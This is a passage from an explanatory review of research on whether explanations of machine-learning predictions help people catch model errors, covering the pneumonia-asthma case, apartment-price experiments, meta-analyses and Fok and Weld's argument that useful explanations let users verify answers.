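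However, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, and the margins of error for the two results overlap. People can't have learned anything about fake reviews from random highlighting. More likely, any kind of explanation made them readier to follow a model that was much better than they were. The theorem describes the best a rational user could do, and a rational user with no task knowledge would have followed the model from the start. These users were doing worse than that, so they could improve just by deferring more. An explanation that works this way can bring people's accuracy closer to the model's but can't raise it above the model's.

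### An experiment with the names removed

To see what happens when people can't use their intuitions, Chen and colleagues asked 242 American crowdworkers to judge whether eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only an education level and an age. Half described someone in their twenties with a master's degree, and the other half someone in their late forties who had left education after middle school. The researchers wrote a prediction for each profile and presented it as an AI's, with one of the two features highlighted as the reason.

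One group of 136 participants saw the features' real names. The other 106 participants saw only "feature A" and "feature B", with values such as 0.85 and 0.13. Participants who couldn't see the names agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who could.

In an appendix table, the entries for the group without names match standard deviations, not rates of agreement. They average only about 45%, which is why the table seems to contradict the first figure. If 84 of 106 people agree with a prediction, the standard deviation of their yes-or-no answers is 40.75%, which is the table's first entry. Converting all eight entries back to rates of agreement gives an average of exactly 70.64%, so the main result still holds.

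The converted figures also suggest that participants still had some intuitions without the names. Agreement was about 78% when the highlighted feature's value and the predicted income were both high or both low, and about 64% when one was high and the other low. People apparently assumed that a bigger number meant more money, even without knowing what the number measured.

The other comparison involves 70 participants who saw the names and held the beliefs that the researchers expected, namely that income rises with both education and age and that education matters more. They judged four kinds of prediction:

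| Prediction | Highlighted reason | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The better-educated person earns more | Education | 90.71% |
| The better-educated person earns more | Age | 83.57% |
| The better-educated person earns less | Age | 25.00% |
| The better-educated person earns less | Education | 22.14% |

The first two rows are useful to compare because the predictions are the same and only the reason changes. When the AI said that a 24-year-old with a master's degree earned over $50,000 because of their education, people agreed 127 times out of 140. When it gave the person's age as the reason, which makes little sense for someone so young, they agreed 117 times. So people compare explanations with what they believe about the task, and they become a little more suspicious when the two don't fit.

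Changing the reason moved agreement by only 7 points, while changing the prediction moved it by more than 60. The low agreement in the last two rows may have nothing to do with explanations, since people who ignored the AI would also have rejected those predictions, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

None of these figures measures accuracy, because the profiles were invented and had no true income to compare with participants' answers. Nobody can tell, then, whether the suspicious participants were right to be suspicious. Chen and colleagues also say that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems.

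The gap between 70.64% and 54.32% is hard to interpret because half of the predictions went against common sense by design, so people who could read the names were bound to reject many of them. If nine predictions in ten had been sensible, the rates in the table imply that the 70 participants would have agreed about 81% of the time, more than the group without names. That group arguably agreed too little, although Chen and colleagues describe its higher agreement as over-reliance. By the reasoning in their proof, people who know nothing about a task should always follow a reasonably good model.

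### Asthma and pneumonia

A real case shows what each kind of understanding contributes. In the mid-1990s, a large American project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned a strange one: patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

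The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably notice trouble with their breathing sooner and reach a doctor earlier. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed to stay.

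This model error was unusual because the model agreed with the records. Asthmatics in the test data did die less often, so the rule would have improved the model's measured accuracy on new patients from the same hospitals. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, stresses that models achieve high accuracy by learning such patterns. The rule is wrong only if $f$ is meant to predict whether a patient would die without hospital care, rather than whether the patient died after the usual care. An insurer estimating costs needs the second prediction, and the model is fine for that. So people have to decide what the model should predict before they can look for errors, and they can't work this out from the model or its accuracy.

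Caruana writes that "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." Most people know that asthma is bad for the lungs. Chen and colleagues' alien, without that knowledge, would have understood the rule perfectly and still sent patients with asthma home. Deciding what to do about the rule took more expertise, because the right response depended on where the pattern came from, and the doctors on the project had to explain that. If asthma had protected people from pneumonia, removing the rule would have made the model worse.

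The researchers decided against the neural network. They knew several ways to correct how it handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers instead used logistic regression, a weighted sum in which they could change the weight for asthma.

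Their worry was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It ranked patients slightly better than a random forest (AUC 0.857 against 0.846). It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care.

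This is strong evidence for one part of Rudin's case. Doctors had the knowledge to question the chest-pain pattern, but they couldn't apply it until somebody showed them the pattern. However, this supports reading a model before anyone uses it more than it supports adjusting predictions at the bedside. A team of researchers and doctors caught the asthma rule, and they had time to discuss it at a project meeting. The new model has 56 terms, and a nurse won't review them while a patient is waiting.

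Even Caruana and colleagues could not determine the right correction from the model alone. They suggest either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In an invented example, if a typical patient has a 10% risk and the asthma term lowers it to 7.6%, deleting the term returns it to 10% and reversing the term raises it to 13%. The records can't show which figure is closer to the risk of an asthmatic sent home, because hospitals admitted nearly all asthmatics. Withholding care to find out would be unethical, so the figure has to come from medical judgement.

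Medical knowledge can also lead readers to explain patterns that may be errors. The same model shows a small jump in risk at age 67 and another at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance or their willingness to see a doctor, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though they add that the second jump might be an accident of the data. These are sensible guesses, but a knowledgeable reader could probably have found a reason for a jump at 72 as well, so a plausible explanation isn't enough to tell whether a pattern is an error.

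### The link between a model and the world

The asthma rule is about as simple as a model can get, but reading it was not enough to understand pneumonia. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues more generally that the main obstacle to learning about the world through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is meant to represent, rather than the model's complexity.

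Sullivan's first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board becomes segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The model is completely transparent, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise. To find out whether real neighbourhoods became segregated in this way, researchers had to study why people move, because knowing more about the model would not have answered that question.

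Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong and the network can add to their understanding. The second predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which would suggest that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers presented it as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, but it may be picking up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Opacity therefore can't explain why people can learn so much more from the first network than from the third.

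Sullivan's argument and Chen and colleagues' theorem both imply that a person can understand a model completely and still know nothing about what it represents. But Sullivan is writing about scientists who want to explain a phenomenon. A nurse who needs a reliable figure for a patient can use a well-tested score without understanding why it works.

Treating the link as separate from the model's workings is also a problem. Schelling's readers knew exactly which rule to look for in real neighbourhoods, but researchers studying a neural network first have to find out what it relies on. Dermatologists' knowledge of moles supports the skin-cancer network only if the network is using the mole and not something else in the photograph. Sullivan accepts part of this, and in a later restatement gives most weight to the "higher-level abstract features" that a model relies on and much less to its inner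 details. For a risk score, that seems rather like feature transparency.

Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan misdescribes what people lack. A machine-learning model is built from data, so it already has an empirical connection to the world, unlike a model made of coins on a board. People usually lack knowledge of the causes behind the patterns it finds, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. The asthma case supports this view. Nobody doubted that asthmatics in the records died less often. Doctors could see that the rule was dangerous because they knew that intensive care was the reason.

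Sullivan has since qualified the original claim, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when mistakes would be more harmful, people need stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about how it works. For hospitals and courts, this comes close to Rudin's position. It is a reason to want a readable pneumonia model, though the hospital would still need doctors to read it.

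## Whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes

The doctors who caught the asthma rule studied their model before any hospital relied on it, but judges and nurses see a model's output one case at a time, often in a hurry. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 American crowdworkers, that tested whether people in that position catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works.

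### Four experiments on apartment prices

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model to help them. They saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One model used only two of these facts:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000\times\text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

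One model used only some of the eight facts about each apartment, and the other used all eight. The researchers built the two models to agree closely and, with one exception, chose apartments that both priced the same to the nearest $100,000. Some participants saw the model's arithmetic and others saw only the result, so the groups got nearly identical predictions but saw different amounts of the model. Before starting, all participants had to answer a question about how many of the eight facts their model used, so even those who saw no arithmetic had something close to feature transparency.

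The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then priced twelve more without feedback. For each of the twelve, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predictions for these two were far too high.

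The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw a model. The fourth, with 800 people, tested a warning about the odd apartments.

### Predicting the model's output

People who saw the two-feature arithmetic were much better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. This is the study's clearest success for readable models, but it is unsurprising because the arithmetic was only two multiplications and a subtraction.

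The eight-feature arithmetic had the opposite effect. People who saw it were worse at guessing the model's output than the other groups, including those who saw no arithmetic. This supports Lipton's view that a model's size matters as much as its type. The form of the added complexity matters too. Lage and colleagues (2019) found that people working with sets of rules had more trouble with newly defined concepts than with variables that appeared several times.

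Post-hoc explanations have a weaker record on this test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well 32 undergraduates could predict a neural network's output before and after seeing explanations. The students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, so they weren't quite lay users. The network classified film reviews as favourable or not, and people as earning more or less than $50,000. Hase and Bansal made sure the network was wrong on half of the test cases, so that students couldn't score well just by giving the true answer.

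They tried five kinds of explanation. One, LIME, lists the most influential features with estimated weights. It raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. Another showed the typical past case most similar to the input, as measured by the network. It raised students' accuracy in predicting the effect of edits to the input by nearly 10 points, from a baseline of 63%. These were the only two clear improvements among the twenty comparisons in the main results, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were wide, typically 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other explanations may have helped too.

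An explanation of one prediction can be a poor guide to the next. In one case, the network rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as favourable, and one explanation method gave that single word as the reason. An edited version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words too. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so students couldn't tell from it that the network would switch to unfavourable. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

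Students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions of the network's output. A combination of four methods earned some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve students' predictions. Asking users whether they understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

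Earlier results were also mixed. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it, although some text explanations did help in another study. It also notes that few of these studies measured whether people got better at the task itself.

### Following the model on ordinary apartments

Participants would have estimated the prices of ordinary apartments most accurately by copying the model. In a table that Bansal and colleagues compiled from earlier studies, the average error in the apartment task is about $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow a simple, visible model more closely than a complicated, hidden one, and following the model more closely would have improved their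 estimates.

Seeing how a model worked did not lead people to follow its predictions more closely in any of the three experiments that tested this. In the first, people who saw how a model calculated its predictions from two features said they were slightly more confident in those predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to them. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

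For the third experiment, the researchers used a more sensitive measure called weight of advice. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate, the weight is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and ends at $1.2 million has given the model a weight of one half. This weight distinguishes people who moved towards the model from people who agreed with it from the start. It did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complicated hidden one either. It also did not matter whether the advice was labelled "model" or "human expert".

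The appendix compares everyone who saw a model's workings with everyone who didn't. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the workings deviated slightly more from the model's predictions in the first experiment, but slightly less in the third. Both differences were statistically significant, but because they conflict, neither is a good basis for a general conclusion.

### Correcting the model on odd apartments

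All four experiments included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model prices it at $1,050,000 for the bathrooms plus $726,000 for the area, minus $260,000, or about $1.5 million. With one bathroom the prediction would be $816,000, so the visible arithmetic shows that the error comes from the $700,000 the model adds for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home.

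Participants had enough task knowledge to suspect the price. In the first experiment, people without a model gave lower estimates for the odd apartments than people with one. The model's number evidently pulled estimates upwards, and anyone who saw the workings had the means to resist it. They resisted it less. The table shows how much less they departed from the model's price for this apartment, calculated from the published test statistics:

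| Experiment | People compared | Shortfall in correction among those who saw the workings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2. Prices a tenth as high | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | 0.00 (not significant) |

In the first experiment, the shortfall was roughly $37,000, small compared with the $700,000 the model added for the extra bathrooms. So people who saw how the model worked could still correct its mistakes. But proponents of readable models expect people to do better when they can see the workings, and in the first two experiments they did worse.

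The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. People who saw how the model worked made larger errors on this apartment in both experiments. In the first experiment, however, their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's price. That is hard to reconcile with the larger errors, because an estimate between the true price and the model's price can move away from the true price only by moving towards the model's. The invented apartment is therefore better evidence.

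The third experiment did not find that seeing how the model worked made people worse at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who had already estimated each apartment's price themselves were more likely to have noticed the strange layout before any arithmetic distracted them. These people also saw their first estimate again when they revised it. In the earlier experiments, people had instead guessed the model's output. Those who could see its workings guessed well, so they may have fixed on a number that was too high.

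The fourth experiment partly separated these explanations. It dropped the step in which people guessed the model's output, and the harm came back, so that step can't be the whole cause. Half of the participants also saw a red message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The message moved estimates away from the model's price by about a third of a standard deviation. People who saw it gave the same estimates for the three-bathroom apartment whether the model was visible or hidden.

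The result was less clear for a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet and which the model priced at $1.14 million. The shortfall was 0.35 without the message and 0.16 with it. The 0.16 shortfall could easily be due to chance, but the message may have reduced the harm without removing it.

The researchers attribute the harm to information overload, in which people busy with the numbers on the screen overlook what is odd about the case. The fourth experiment fits that account well. However, the remedy has limited scope because the message also told people which facts to look at. Whoever writes such a warning must already know that the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms matters and that the model ignores it. Holstein and colleagues' repeated reminders about missing house facts also directed people to the relevant information.

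The researchers had read the model, noticed its large weight on bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments to exploit that weakness. They say this would have been harder with a black box. As in the pneumonia project, people who study a readable model in advance can find the kinds of cases it will get wrong. But showing the same formula to someone who is pricing one apartment may distract them from that apartment.

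### Explanations beside a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to produce complementary performance in earlier studies partly because people can correct few of the mistakes of a model that is much more accurate than they are. They therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Crowdworkers judged beer reviews and book reviews, where the model was right 84% of the time, and answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test, where it was right 65% of the time.

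They also compared explanations against showing the recommendation with a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. This was a tougher comparison than the recommendation alone. For the review tasks, they first adjusted the scores to match how often the model had been right on other reviews, so each score summarized the model's record.

On all three tasks, people who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were more accurate than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the model alone.

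Adding explanations did not significantly improve on this. With the most influential words highlighted, accuracy on beer reviews was 88%. Explaining the two leading answers did no better, and neither did explanations written by a person instead of a program. Explaining the second answer only when the model was unsure made people less likely to follow doubtful recommendations, but it did not significantly raise accuracy.

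On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's top answer made people more accurate when that answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy stayed about the same. For a judge or nurse who is there to catch the model's errors, this is still a bad result.

For book reviews, however, the same explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues think that seeing these obvious errors taught them to be wary. If so, the participants' own ability to judge the reviews kept them from being misled by a persuasive explanation.

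People still liked the best explanations, which were written by a person and adapted to the model's confidence. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score. Technical training may not prevent this kind of misplaced trust. Bansal and colleagues cite research by Kaur and others in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

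According to Guo and colleagues, performance on reviews did not improve because the explanations contained little useful information that readers had not already taken from the text. They recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people tend to miss.

### What the pooled studies add

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores had a significant effect on how well people and models performed together. They suggest that researchers put less effort into both. That seems a little hasty for confidence scores, given Bansal and colleagues' results, and the experiments varied so much that an average could hide both successes and failures.

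The relative skill of the person and the model mattered far more. When the person was better, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the model was better, they did 0.54 worse than the model alone. On decisions between fixed options, which include nearly everything discussed so far, combinations did 0.27 worse than the better partner alone. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, they did 0.19 better, though that gain could be due to chance.

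In the 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues link explanations to larger gains over the person alone, but they report no such link for gains over whichever of the two, the person or the AI, performs better alone. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the result as something to test in future experiments.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled classification studies from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in the comparison between showing an AI's prediction with an explanation and showing the prediction alone. Adding an explanation improved task performance only slightly on average, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

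Two individual experiments are consistent with this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from about 65% to 62%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who saw a neutral written explanation and lower among those who saw explanations designed to vary in persuasiveness.

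Explanations may help more when people also learn the right answer after each case, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included such feedback. The typical study gave people about 30 cases and no practice. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, although the margin of error included zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

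A person who sees the reason for each prediction and then the true answer can learn which reasons tend to accompany mistakes. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem, because the true answers are new evidence. People in the apartment experiments couldn't learn this way about the odd apartments, because feedback stopped after the practice round, in which no one-bedroom apartment had more than one bathroom.

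But the evidence is limited, because only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and no study varied feedback while holding everything else constant. Studies with feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback on every review, but they also picked examples on which the model was no better than people, which makes gains more likely with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked the other factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time, which is some support, but only an experiment that assigns feedback at random can show whether feedback is the cause.

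### What the participants could contribute

Most of the people in the individual experiments above were crowdworkers. The apartment experiments paid them a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for examining an unusual floor plan carefully. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for accuracy, so low effort is a less likely explanation for their results. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between how much crowdworkers and other participants gained from AI, but in the 2026 update crowdworkers gained less.

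Results from experts are scarcer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses a study of dermatologists in which explanations did not improve on the AI's advice alone. Combining the doctors' independent judgements with the AI's raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Across sixteen tests of advice with explanations, mostly on reviews and logic questions, this kind of combination did better in eleven. The disappointing results for explanations are therefore not confined to novices, but one study of dermatologists is limited evidence about doctors in general.

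A more important limit is that participants in these experiments mostly had no information that the model lacked. Experiments that deliberately withheld facts from an algorithm are therefore better evidence about a nurse who knows about a patient's blood thinners when the model does not.

The fourth apartment experiment comes closest to the nurse's situation. It used only the two-feature model, which ignores bedrooms. Participants could see that the apartment had just one bedroom, and those who saw the formula could check that it left out bedrooms, as the second step of Rudin's argument requires. When they were given no warning, they still corrected the model's price less than people who saw no formula.

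However, the number of bedrooms was one of eight facts in a list, and participants could easily overlook it. A nurse who has just heard a patient mention blood thinners already has that fact in mind. If overload kept participants in the apartment experiments from catching mistakes by making them miss the odd detail, it should be less of a problem for someone who knows the detail before looking at the model.

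## Explanations that let people check the answer

People who saw the formula behind an apartment price knew how the model had reached it, but they could not tell from the formula whether the price was right. Fok and Weld think this is the main reason explanations so often disappoint. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the user verify the answer. They consider it largely irrelevant to someone making a single decision whether the explanation also describes the model's real reasoning.

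### A path through a maze

Their main example is a maze in which the user has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the user can either trust it or search the maze, and a user who searches the maze doesn't need the AI. If the AI also draws a path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. If the path reaches the exit without crossing one, the answer is correct, however the AI found it.

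Many problems in computer science are hard to solve but easy to check. One is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. A network of 50 points has about 7 × 10²³ possible colourings, and finding one that works may take a very long time. Checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once. Fok and Weld want a similar division of labour, in which the AI searches for an answer and the person checks it.

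Suppose the AI is right with probability $m$, the user can always tell whether it is right, and the user solves the remaining cases alone with probability $h$. Together they are right with probability

$$m+(1-m)h.$$

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. With this AI, a person who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82%, and a person who is right 50% of the time alone reaches 55%. Even a very poor AI can therefore produce complementary performance if people can check its answers. These figures assume that people are just as accurate on the pictures the AI gets wrong as on the rest, which is optimistic if some pictures are hard for both people and the AI.

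In the maze example, the user can check only a "yes" answer, because an AI that answers "no" has no path to draw. If the line crosses a wall, the AI's reason is bad, but another path may still exist. An incomplete explanation can also help. Fok and Weld expect that a line covering 90% of the route would save the user enough effort to be useful.

This position conflicts with Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations may misdescribe the model. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and others can still check the justification. The weights of a large linear model are a completely accurate account of how it works, but nobody can use them to verify a prediction. Even with the small seizure score, a nurse who adds up the points has verified the total but not the risk that goes with it. Fok and Weld do accept that accurate accounts of a model's reasoning may help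 developers fix it and help users learn, over time, what it is good at.

### A birthplace and a film review

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can be enough to verify one answer but not another. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI says that Albert Einstein came from Ulm and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the biography can verify the answer from that sentence alone. In the other, the AI classifies a film review as favourable and highlights the opening, where the reviewer admires the special effects. The reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, so the highlighting saves no work.

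That review shows how an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, for instance by calling the same review unfavourable because it mentions Hollywood. Some readers would wrongly reject the answer along with the reason. More careful readers would realise that the answer could still be right, but they would have to read the review to find out.

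Fok and Weld think these two problems explain why seeing an AI's reasons rarely helps people with individual decisions. They allow for exceptions when the reason is absurd enough. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the doctor should distrust the AI, but still doesn't know whether the patient has cancer.

### Twenty-nine results

To support the thesis, Fok and Weld compiled a table of 29 results from published experiments. For each one, they recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone:

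| Explanation enables verification | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia questions, factual questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The three exceptions in the second row are weak evidence that explanations help, because people in those experiments also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Two of these exceptions come from Bansal and colleagues' work on reviews and logic questions.

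Such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. Five results picked at random from the 29 would all be among the eight successes only about once in 2,100 tries. But that calculation is meaningful only if the people who judged the explanations didn't know how the experiments had turned out. Fok and Weld give no procedure for deciding what enables verification, and presumably they filled in both columns themselves.

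Some of Fok and Weld's classifications are debatable. Two of the experiments asked multiple-choice questions about long texts and supplied written arguments for the answers. Fok and Weld class the arguments as verifiable in the experiment that succeeded and as unverifiable in the one that failed. They may have had a good reason, because people in the successful experiment could interact with the AI, and asking follow-up questions is one way to check an argument. It is harder to defend classing the explanations for Bansal and colleagues' logic questions as unverifiable. Those were written arguments too, and Fok and Weld elsewhere name puzzles and mathematical problems as tasks whose solutions people can demonstrate to one another. If both of these results moved to the first row, the record of verifiable explanations would fall from five successes in five cases to five in seven, which is still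 good.

The thesis may also be true by definition. If "verifiable" just means that people can use the explanation to tell whether the answer is right, then naturally they make better decisions with it. Fok and Weld admit that their theory may look self-evident. To test it, researchers would have to judge how verifiable an explanation is before they find out whether it helped.

A variant of the maze in which the user must say which of three exits has the shortest route would allow such a test. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to the recommended exit won't produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits will. The second prediction is a little surprising, since the user can compare the lengths of the three lines but can't see whether the AI missed a shorter route to one of the exits. People who did well would be relying partly on trust that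 the AI had found the shortest routes.

Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's thesis. They point out that a general statement about a model's accuracy doesn't let people check any particular answer, but can still help if it warns them that the model is unreliable and they then make better use of their private information. Their results on random highlighting don't refute Fok and Weld, however, because the highlighting only brought people closer to a model that performed better than they did.

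The experiments on private information are a more serious problem for Fok and Weld's thesis. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' study, a list of the algorithm's features didn't let people verify any forecast, but it still helped them use what only they knew. The thesis is plausible for people who must accept or reject an answer and know nothing that the AI doesn't, but it is probably false as a claim about every useful explanation.

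### What a person must know in order to check

Someone checking a path through a maze must know that it can't cross walls. That takes some knowledge of the task, but much less than solving the maze does. Fok and Weld agree that nobody can verify an answer without knowing enough about the task to recognise a solution. Their thesis is therefore compatible with Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorem that explanations can't help users who know nothing about the task.

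Psychologists had already asked a similar question about groups of people, namely when one member who has the right answer can convince the others. They call this property of a task demonstrability. Patrick Laughlin and his co-authors, whose work Fok and Weld summarise, gave four conditions for it:

1. The group agrees on a system for expressing the problem, such as a language or the rules of algebra.
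2. There is enough information to find a solution within that system.
3. The members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

In experiments on mathematical problems that met these conditions, a group could solve the problem if just one member had the right answer. The maze was roughly the same situation, with an AI in place of that member.

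Predictions about reoffending don't meet the second condition. Whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years depends partly on events that haven't happened, so neither the defendant's file nor an explanation of the prediction can settle it. A judge can check that the defendant's age is correct and that the points were added correctly, but these checks can't show whether the defendant will be arrested.

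Waiting for the outcome doesn't verify a risk estimate either. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Many researchers would say the lender was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance on an AI appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person. For a risk score, that expectation has to come from the score's record on many earlier cases.

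Whether an explanation meets the third condition depends on the reader. A physicist can check a worked solution to a hard physics problem, but most other people can't. Fok and Weld recognise that the decision-maker's characteristics matter, but the yes-or-no column in their table doesn't show who the participants were.

Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) revisited the concept of demonstrability in group research more than 40 years after Laughlin's early work on it. Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, says in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (KU School of Business, 2022) that there had previously been no way to measure it. There is now a 12-item questionnaire, which about 200 people used to rate a team project they had worked on. Their ratings may be influenced by how well the project went, so this isn't yet an independent measure.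 But a similar questionnaire for explanations, completed before an experiment, would largely answer the charge of circularity.

### Checking answers from language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one, and can supply links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations or links help people catch mistakes. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time, with or without an explanation and with or without three links.

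| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations alone made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links alone helped in both cases, as Fok and Weld would expect. But people's average accuracy with links was only 2.6 percentage points higher than the AI's own 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

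Which combination is best depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they did here, adding an explanation to the links would improve their overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Current models are right much more often than that on most factual questions. The explanation would then raise overall accuracy by making people agree with the AI more often, but it would also make them worse at catching its mistakes.

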